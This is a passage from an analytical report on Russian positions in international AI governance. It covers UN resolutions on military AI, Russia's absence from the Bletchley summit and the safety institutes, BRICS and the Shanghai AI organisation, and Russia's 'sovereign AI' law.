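Russia couldn't stop the Compact, so it has tried to limit how often the UN repeats it. At the summit, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Vershinin said that provisions without consensus placed no obligations on Russia and that other UN documents could not reproduce them automatically (United Nations, *Summit of the Future / Russia*). The following May, the Russian Federation (2025) asked the drafters of a declaration on sustainable development to replace a mention of the Summit of the Future with a mention of an earlier summit it considered more relevant.

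The review of the World Summit on the Information Society gave Russia a larger opportunity to object. The summit, held in 2003 and 2005, produced the UN's founding texts on internet governance, which Zinovieva prefers because they emphasized the special role of states in security. The General Assembly reviewed them in December 2025. In its edits to UN DESA's *Zero Draft* of the outcome, Russia changed "Reaffirming" the Pact and the Compact to "Taking note" of them, which in diplomatic drafting means acknowledging a text without endorsing it. Where the draft welcomed work on aligning the summit's goals with the Compact, Russia commented that the point was controversial because Russia had not joined the Compact and the Compact was not legally binding.

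Other edits closely match Zinovieva's complaints. Russia changed "gender digital divides" to a divide "between man and woman" and added a paragraph on respect for national laws and priorities. It kept the paragraph reaffirming multistakeholder cooperation but proposed another on defining what each participant should do. In this document, at least, Russia was willing to accept the participation of companies and NGOs if governments could set the terms.

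### Resolution 79/239 and military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea led the work on resolution 79/239, which the UN General Assembly adopted under the title *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024). Its 22 sponsors included the United States and many of its allies, but also Brazil, Chile, Kenya, the Philippines and Singapore. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons.

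In the First Committee, which handles disarmament, 165 states voted for the draft and only Russia and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations. Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the General Assembly record.

Russia's first objection is that a forum for discussing military AI already exists. In its 2025 submission to the Secretary-General, Russia described the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as the "optimal" one. The group decides by consensus and, in Russia's view, balances humanitarian concerns against states' legitimate defence interests. Russia also accepted that the UN Disarmament Commission could take up questions the group did not cover.

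The group is well suited to talks on autonomous weapons, and Bruun and colleagues report that most states still prefer to hold them there. It is less clearly suited to talks on AI that analyses intelligence or plans logistics. Russia argues that the group's work already extends beyond lethal autonomous weapons, but inside the group it has joined China, Israel and the United States in insisting on the word "lethal" in the description of its subject. Most members want to drop the word so that the talks cover every autonomous weapon. Russia's effort to keep the subject narrow makes it hard for Russia to argue that the group is broad enough for all military AI.

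The second objection is to "responsible" use. The 2025 submission describes its criteria as "unknown to international law" and promoted by Western states. Russia traces the idea to the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started outside the UN. Konstantin Vorontsov, a Foreign Ministry arms control official, told the First Committee that such summits were an attempt to agree standards "behind closed doors" and then present them to everyone else for approval (Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*).

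His suspicion about where the resolution's language came from is reasonable, since the same two countries started the summits and led the resolution. But most UN drafts begin with a few sponsors, and in the Assembly every state can propose changes and vote. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* notes that before 2024, states had discussed military AI as a whole only in smaller groups outside the UN. The resolution moved the subject into the universal forum that Russia says it wants.

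### The position in June 2026

In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution, 80/58, by 167 votes to 5. Russia and North Korea were joined in opposing it by Burundi, Israel and the United States, which had sponsored the first resolution a year earlier. Russia can therefore no longer describe the process simply as a Western project. The new resolution convened three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, and Russia submitted a nine-page working paper for them.

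The paper accepts a multilateral dialogue on military AI in principle, provided that states run it by consensus and NGOs only advise. Russia wants the expert group to continue under a new mandate after 2026. It opposes a new working group, partly because the UN is short of money. It also considers discussing bans premature until states agree on basic terms, including the definition of AI.

Russia extends its criticism of the summits to regional initiatives. It argues that because their membership is limited, their conclusions can't reflect the views of all states or serve as a basis for later UN work. This is a fair objection to treating a regional text as a global standard. But Russia also considers it inappropriate for the UN even to discuss promoting regional dialogue. Such dialogue could help neighbours avoid misreading each other's systems without binding anyone else.

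The paper asks who would judge whether a state's use is "responsible", and by what criteria. This is a good question because a vague standard lets powerful states excuse themselves and accuse their rivals. Russia's alternative has much the same weakness, since it relies on existing humanitarian law, leaves each state to decide what human control means in practice, and would make any exchange of information voluntary. The paper also rejects "reliability" as a subjective, non-legal concept for the talks, but then lists greater reliability among the ways to keep weapons under human control. Russia evidently accepts reliability as an engineering goal but not as an international standard that other states could hold Russia to.

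The paper returns to Vershinin's rule that topics for discussion should come from documents that all states support. Russia says the Pact for the Future and resolution 79/239 do not have that support.

### Consensus and the power to block

A consensus rule, however, lets one state block all the others. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention for more than ten years, and by the end of 2025 they had agreed on general principles but no new instrument. In September 2025, 42 of them declared that they were ready to move towards negotiations, while others, including Russia, saw no need for new law. A state that opposes new restrictions loses nothing in a forum that can't adopt any without its consent. Bruun and colleagues note that some governments find the General Assembly attractive because it doesn't need consensus, and because every state has a mission in New York while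 some have none in Geneva. Russia's working paper inadvertently supports their argument by advising against taking military AI to the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus body, because that forum has long failed to make progress on its programme of work.

One practical argument for consensus is that rules on weapons achieve less if the countries that build them stay out. States went outside the UN to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and Russia, China and the United States joined neither treaty. In 2025 the First Committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in the command of nuclear weapons by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, but Russia and the United States opposed it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Such a majority can put pressure on the nuclear powers, but it can't make them change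 how they run their arsenals.

Russia doesn't always wait for consensus itself. Its November 2026 draft on the Panel and the Dialogue went to a vote that divided member states. By the standard Russia applies to military AI, that draft could not serve as a basis for further work either.

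## How do they see the Bletchley summit, Western safety institutes and Russia's place outside them?

RIAC has published very little about the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and apparently nothing about the AI safety institutes that came out of it. Its contributors complain more broadly that a few rich countries write rules for AI while most of the world stays outside. That fairly describes the position of many developing countries, but Russia is absent for other reasons. Russia's alternatives, the BRICS group and a new organisation in Shanghai, also have limited memberships.

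### What the countries at Bletchley agreed

Britain hosted the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which deals mainly with "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The signatories warned that such models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm through misuse or because they don't act as people intend. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to base national policies on it, and to support an international research network. They set no limits on what companies could build. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, still called the declaration a solid start.

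China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine took part in the Bletchley summit, but Russia did not. It is unclear whether Britain invited Russia. A few days before the summit, a spokesman for Prime Minister Rishi Sunak refused to discuss "invite lists", The Independent reported. British ministers did explain why they had invited China. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly argued that Britain couldn't protect itself from AI's risks if it excluded a leading AI nation, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. Sunak said he wanted at least to try to engage "all of the world's leading AI powers", according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*.

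By that standard Britain could have left Russia out simply for being behind in AI, but Kenya, Rwanda and Ukraine attended without being leading AI powers. If Britain decided not to invite Russia, the war in Ukraine is the more likely reason.

Britain also launched the world's first AI safety institute. Ministers told the UK Parliament that month that it would test advanced models and give the state its own expertise. The United States announced one too. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments proposed an international network of these institutes. The network started in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU. Its founders included Kenya and Singapore but not China or Russia.

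### One clause from RIAC

Martirosyan mentions Bletchley once. In her view, "criticism of the Bletchley Park Summit outcome" was a major reason the United States proposed its March 2024 General Assembly resolution. She puts the phrase in quotation marks without saying whose words they are, and cites no American statement about the motive.

Her explanation is plausible. The Assembly adopted the resolution less than five months after the summit, and a text open to all 193 UN members would have been a good answer to critics who thought 28 countries were too few. But the United States may have gone to the UN mainly to carry out what it had agreed at Bletchley, rather than to answer critics. The declaration's signatories had already promised to continue the discussion in existing international forums, and had welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity.

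RIAC's silence is poor evidence of hostility, because other Russian reactions were mild. TASS quoted the declaration without criticising it, and Interfax's *Ukraine signs Bletchley Declaration on safe use of AI* was also neutral. In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, the Moscow scholars Pomozova and Litvak (2025) listed Bletchley among the signs that countries had begun to cooperate. They doubted that cooperation would lead to a treaty, because states fear that any verification system would benefit their competitors.

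RIAC's authors haven't dealt with the best argument for the safety institutes. The UN's scientific panel found in 2026 that most countries lack the expertise to evaluate the most capable models. If the UN is to set rules for these models, it will need evidence from people who have tested them, and those people work mostly for a few governments and the companies that build them. Russia could reasonably object that it has no say in how the institutes choose their tests, but that would be a reason to open the network to more countries rather than to do without one.

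The later summits also do not look much like the work of a Western bloc. At the Paris summit of February 2025, China, India, France and Canada signed the final statement while Britain and the United States refused, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. Twycross (2025), a British minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, called the Paris meeting a setback for managing AI risks. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the organisers left any follow-up out of the programme. A year later Russia endorsed the New Delhi declaration alongside China and the United States, so it is no longer outside the summit series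 that began at Bletchley.

### The 118 countries

Martirosyan's broader charge is that AI initiatives tend to form around the G7, while 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, remain outside them. She takes the number from UNCTAD, which took it from the UN's Advisory Body on AI. The count covers seven initiatives, which UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025) lists:

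- the OECD's recommendation on AI (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2023)
- the G7's Hiroshima Process (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Declaration (2024)
- the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2024).

The 118 countries were not party to any of the seven initiatives. In a policy brief, *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence* (2025), UNCTAD specified that these were outside the UN. UN Geneva (2025) omitted this qualification when it reported the finding, and described the 118 as missing from global discussions of AI governance altogether. That is wrong, because the General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024. Martirosyan more carefully applies the number to initiatives led by G7 members, although she names only three of the seven.

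Russia is almost certainly not one of the 118, because it belongs to the G20, whose principles are on the list. The same is true of Brazil, China, India and South Africa. The 118 are mostly smaller and poorer countries. UNCTAD's concern for them has little to do with Moscow's, and it would be just as valid if Russia rejoined every Western body. Many of these countries supply the rare-earth metals that AI hardware needs, or the workers who moderate content. UNCTAD fears that rules written without them will overlook pollution from mining and poor working conditions.

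UNCTAD also recommends a different remedy from Russia's. It wants companies, researchers and civil society to join governments in governing AI, because it thinks governments know too little about the technology to govern it alone.

Martirosyan's count is now somewhat out of date, but her point about who writes the rules has held up better. In May 2024 the Hiroshima Process opened a Friends Group for governments that support its aims, and 59 countries and regions had joined by November 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025) ("Report on International Trends"). But the G7 had finished its principles and code of conduct in December 2023, before the group existed, so countries that joined later could support the rules but hadn't written them.

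### Russia's own grievance

Russia is excluded mostly because of its war in Ukraine. The Council of Europe expelled it in March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion, so Russia took no part in negotiating that organisation's AI convention. Other non-members did, and Israel and the United States were among the first to sign it.

Russia also objects to Western sanctions. Vasily Nebenzya, its ambassador to the UN, raised them in December 2024 at a Security Council meeting on AI that the United States had called. He reminded the Council that the United States had promised a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" in its resolution that March. He said that on 11 December the US Commerce Department had blacklisted four more Russian technology companies, including NtechLab, which makes facial recognition software. According to TASS's *Russia’s UN envoy criticizes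 US for double standards on AI technologies*, he accused the Americans of imposing rules on others while exempting themselves, and of getting rid of competitors.

The resolution's language is in tension with a blacklist, but it is less clear that Washington was trying to remove a competitor. Police can use facial recognition to identify protesters as well as criminals, so a government can have reasons other than market share to restrict a supplier. Nebenzya also left out the war, without which Western sanctions on Russian technology would be far narrower.

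The Moscow Times (2024), an independent newspaper, gave the usual reply to such complaints, which is that Russia's leaders caused the exclusion its diplomats now protest against. It said the invasion of Ukraine had driven technology workers out of the country, reduced the money available for investment, and brought sanctions that cut Russia off from the chips AI needs. The invasion had also isolated Russia while researchers elsewhere were working together.

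The reply is right about the exclusion but explains only part of Russia's weakness in AI. RIAC's authors were already writing about Russia's lag in 2021. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, agrees that the war, sanctions and emigration widened the gap, but he puts more weight on weak property rights and the lack of independent courts. Research spending as a share of Russia's economy has barely changed since 2010. Kiselev recalls that the American historian of science Loren Graham told his hosts at a 2016 economic forum in St Petersburg that they wanted "the milk without the cow", meaning technology without the institutions that make it profitable.

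Kiselev's best example is Nebius, a company in the Netherlands set up by Arkady Volozh, a founder of the Russian internet company Yandex. In 2025 Nebius signed a multibillion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev thinks no company based in Russia could have won that contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because foreign customers don't want Russian state agencies to see their data.

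Russia already preferred the UN before its isolation, and a presidential envoy argued for UN rules on AI at RIAC in 2019. Isolation made the UN more valuable to Moscow, because the Council of Europe could expel Russia and the G7 can ignore it, but in the General Assembly Russia has the same vote as every other member.

### BRICS as a caucus

Several RIAC authors see BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members) as a way to gather support for Russia's positions. In *BRICS Agenda for Digital Sovereignty* (2024), Ignatov and Zinovieva call its members "hawks of sovereignty" and expect the group to agree on common principles, promote them at the UN and then spread them to other developing countries. China has largely set the group's agenda on digital infrastructure, and Russia has largely set it on information security.

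They also admit that BRICS countries have different digital priorities. Brazil and South Africa put getting people online first. Brazil has joined the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, which Russia, China and South Africa regard as a threat to sovereignty.

In his policy brief of the same year, Ignatov examined the group's five new members. He expected Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to share Russia and China's strict approach to online content. Ethiopia, where fewer than one person in five used the internet in 2022, had more basic needs. He concluded that BRICS cooperates well on digital matters when its members' interests already coincide, or when one or two countries lead strongly enough to overcome disagreement. It has achieved much less where national markets differ a lot, as in the regulation of online platforms. Ignatov wrote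 little about AI in particular, but regulating it looks more like regulating platforms, given how far apart the members are in technology.

Ignatov and Zinovieva claim that BRICS members vote similarly at the UN on information security. Their record on AI is mixed. Brazil, China, Egypt and India backed Russia's draft on the UN's new AI bodies in November 2026, but Brazil sponsored the 2024 resolution on military AI that Russia voted against.

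The BRICS leaders issued their first joint statement on AI governance at their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025. They put the UN at the centre, gave governments the leading role and affirmed each country's right to regulate AI in its own way. They also asked for easier access to AI technology and components. Much of this matches what RIAC's authors want, though the leaders were more welcoming to companies and civil society than Zinovieva is, and they accepted that regional and multistakeholder frameworks could complement the UN's work.

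The BRICS leaders' statement is weaker on the dangers that concerned the countries at Bletchley. The leaders called for caution in research on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work), but the harms they named were inequality and dependence on the few who control it. They also wanted human oversight, protection against malicious use and independent audits for bias. They didn't propose a body to test the most capable models, so BRICS has no counterpart to the safety institutes.

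The Rio statement is also far from a set of common rules. Sergey Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister who represents Russia in BRICS negotiations, said in December 2025 that he would hesitate to say common BRICS standards on AI were emerging, because members had "not yet" fully defined them. He still called the statement a major achievement, according to TASS's *BRICS countries actively working to harmonize their approaches to AI*.

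### An organisation in Shanghai

Russia has since joined a more formal body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025 and launched in Shanghai a year later. WAICO is intergovernmental, which suits Moscow's view that states should make the rules, but it is separate from the UN.

A preference for the UN is compatible with a group like BRICS, which agrees on positions and takes them to the General Assembly, as European and African states also do. A separate organisation such as WAICO is harder to reconcile with that preference. In Rio, the BRICS leaders insisted that countries avoid duplicating AI governance efforts "at all costs", and Russia argues in the talks on military AI that groups with limited membership can't speak for all states. If that argument applies to the G7, it also applies to WAICO, at least until most of the world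 has joined. WAICO could still be useful to poorer countries if it gives them training and computing power that the UN has no money to provide.

Some Russian scholars defend such groups more openly than RIAC's authors do. Pomozova and Litvak expect the leading powers to set standards that suit themselves, so instead of universal rules they suggest that countries with similar values form "ethical coalitions" and write joint codes of conduct. They think Russia could lead one despite its technical lag, although they call Russia's ethical regulation of AI "unimpressive so far".

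RIAC has also shown interest in joint work with Chinese researchers. It reposted the foreword to *Rewiring*, a report on AI and state power that Bordachev, Sytnik and other Russian and Chinese researchers wrote for the Valdai Discussion Club, a Moscow forum close to the Kremlin. In the foreword, Bordachev stresses the report's independence from states and companies and proposes no international rules.

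### Sovereign AI for export

Russia also wants to sell developing countries an alternative to Western technology. Promoting Russian AI abroad is one aim of its first federal law on AI, which took effect on 1 September 2026. The law covers models with at least a billion parameters and defines two favoured categories. A Russian developer must control a "sovereign" model throughout its life and be able to reproduce it in full. A "national" model may include foreign components under open licences. Models in both categories must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and pass a state check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

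The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concludes in *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad* that such systems may only shift buyers' dependence from one supplier to another. Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's AI effort, is looking for customers in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that can't afford to build their own systems. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, admits that the first products may be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but says they will be cheaper and easier to adapt. The law doesn't specify whether a foreign government would receive a copy of the model or only access to a service in Russia. If it received only access, Russian agencies might be able to reach that government's data, and a Russian company would control the updates and filters.

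Russia, the supplier, also depends on imported chips. Its imports of graphics processors and other AI chips in 2024 were 84% below their level before the 2022 invasion, although this figure misses some shipments through third countries. In May 2026 Sberbank said it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat, its main AI model.

Asmolov (2026) takes the criticism further in *The rise of AI sovereignty*. He treats AI sovereignty as an idea that authoritarian governments use to influence global AI governance, and links it to "reflexive control", a Soviet military theory about leading an opponent to make the choice you want. This may explain why Moscow promotes the idea, but not why others find it attractive, since a government in Africa can want its own data centres and language models without prompting from Russia.

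The Atlantic Council's questions are more useful to such a government because it could also put them to American and Chinese suppliers. A country that can run and modify its own copy of a model is much less exposed than one that rents access, whoever made the model. RIAC's contributors should welcome that test, given their concern about digital neocolonialism, even though it would rule out some Russian products along with the Western ones.

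### Talks without Russia

Russia was absent from two sets of talks in November 2026. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). RIAC's authors object to this sort of arrangement, in which companies sign beside governments and most countries take no part. But China, the United States, Google and Meta also stayed out, so the Paris Call is a weak example of a bloc setting rules for everyone else.

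The US-China talks matter more. In September 2026 the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), so it is too early to call it a commitment.

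The talks between the United States and China don't fit the picture of a G7 bloc excluding everyone else, because China is Russia's closest partner in AI. They leave out Europe and nearly all developing countries as well as Russia. A rule on human control of military AI would be much less useful without Russia, which has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. But the United States and China can start without Russia, which has no veto in these talks.
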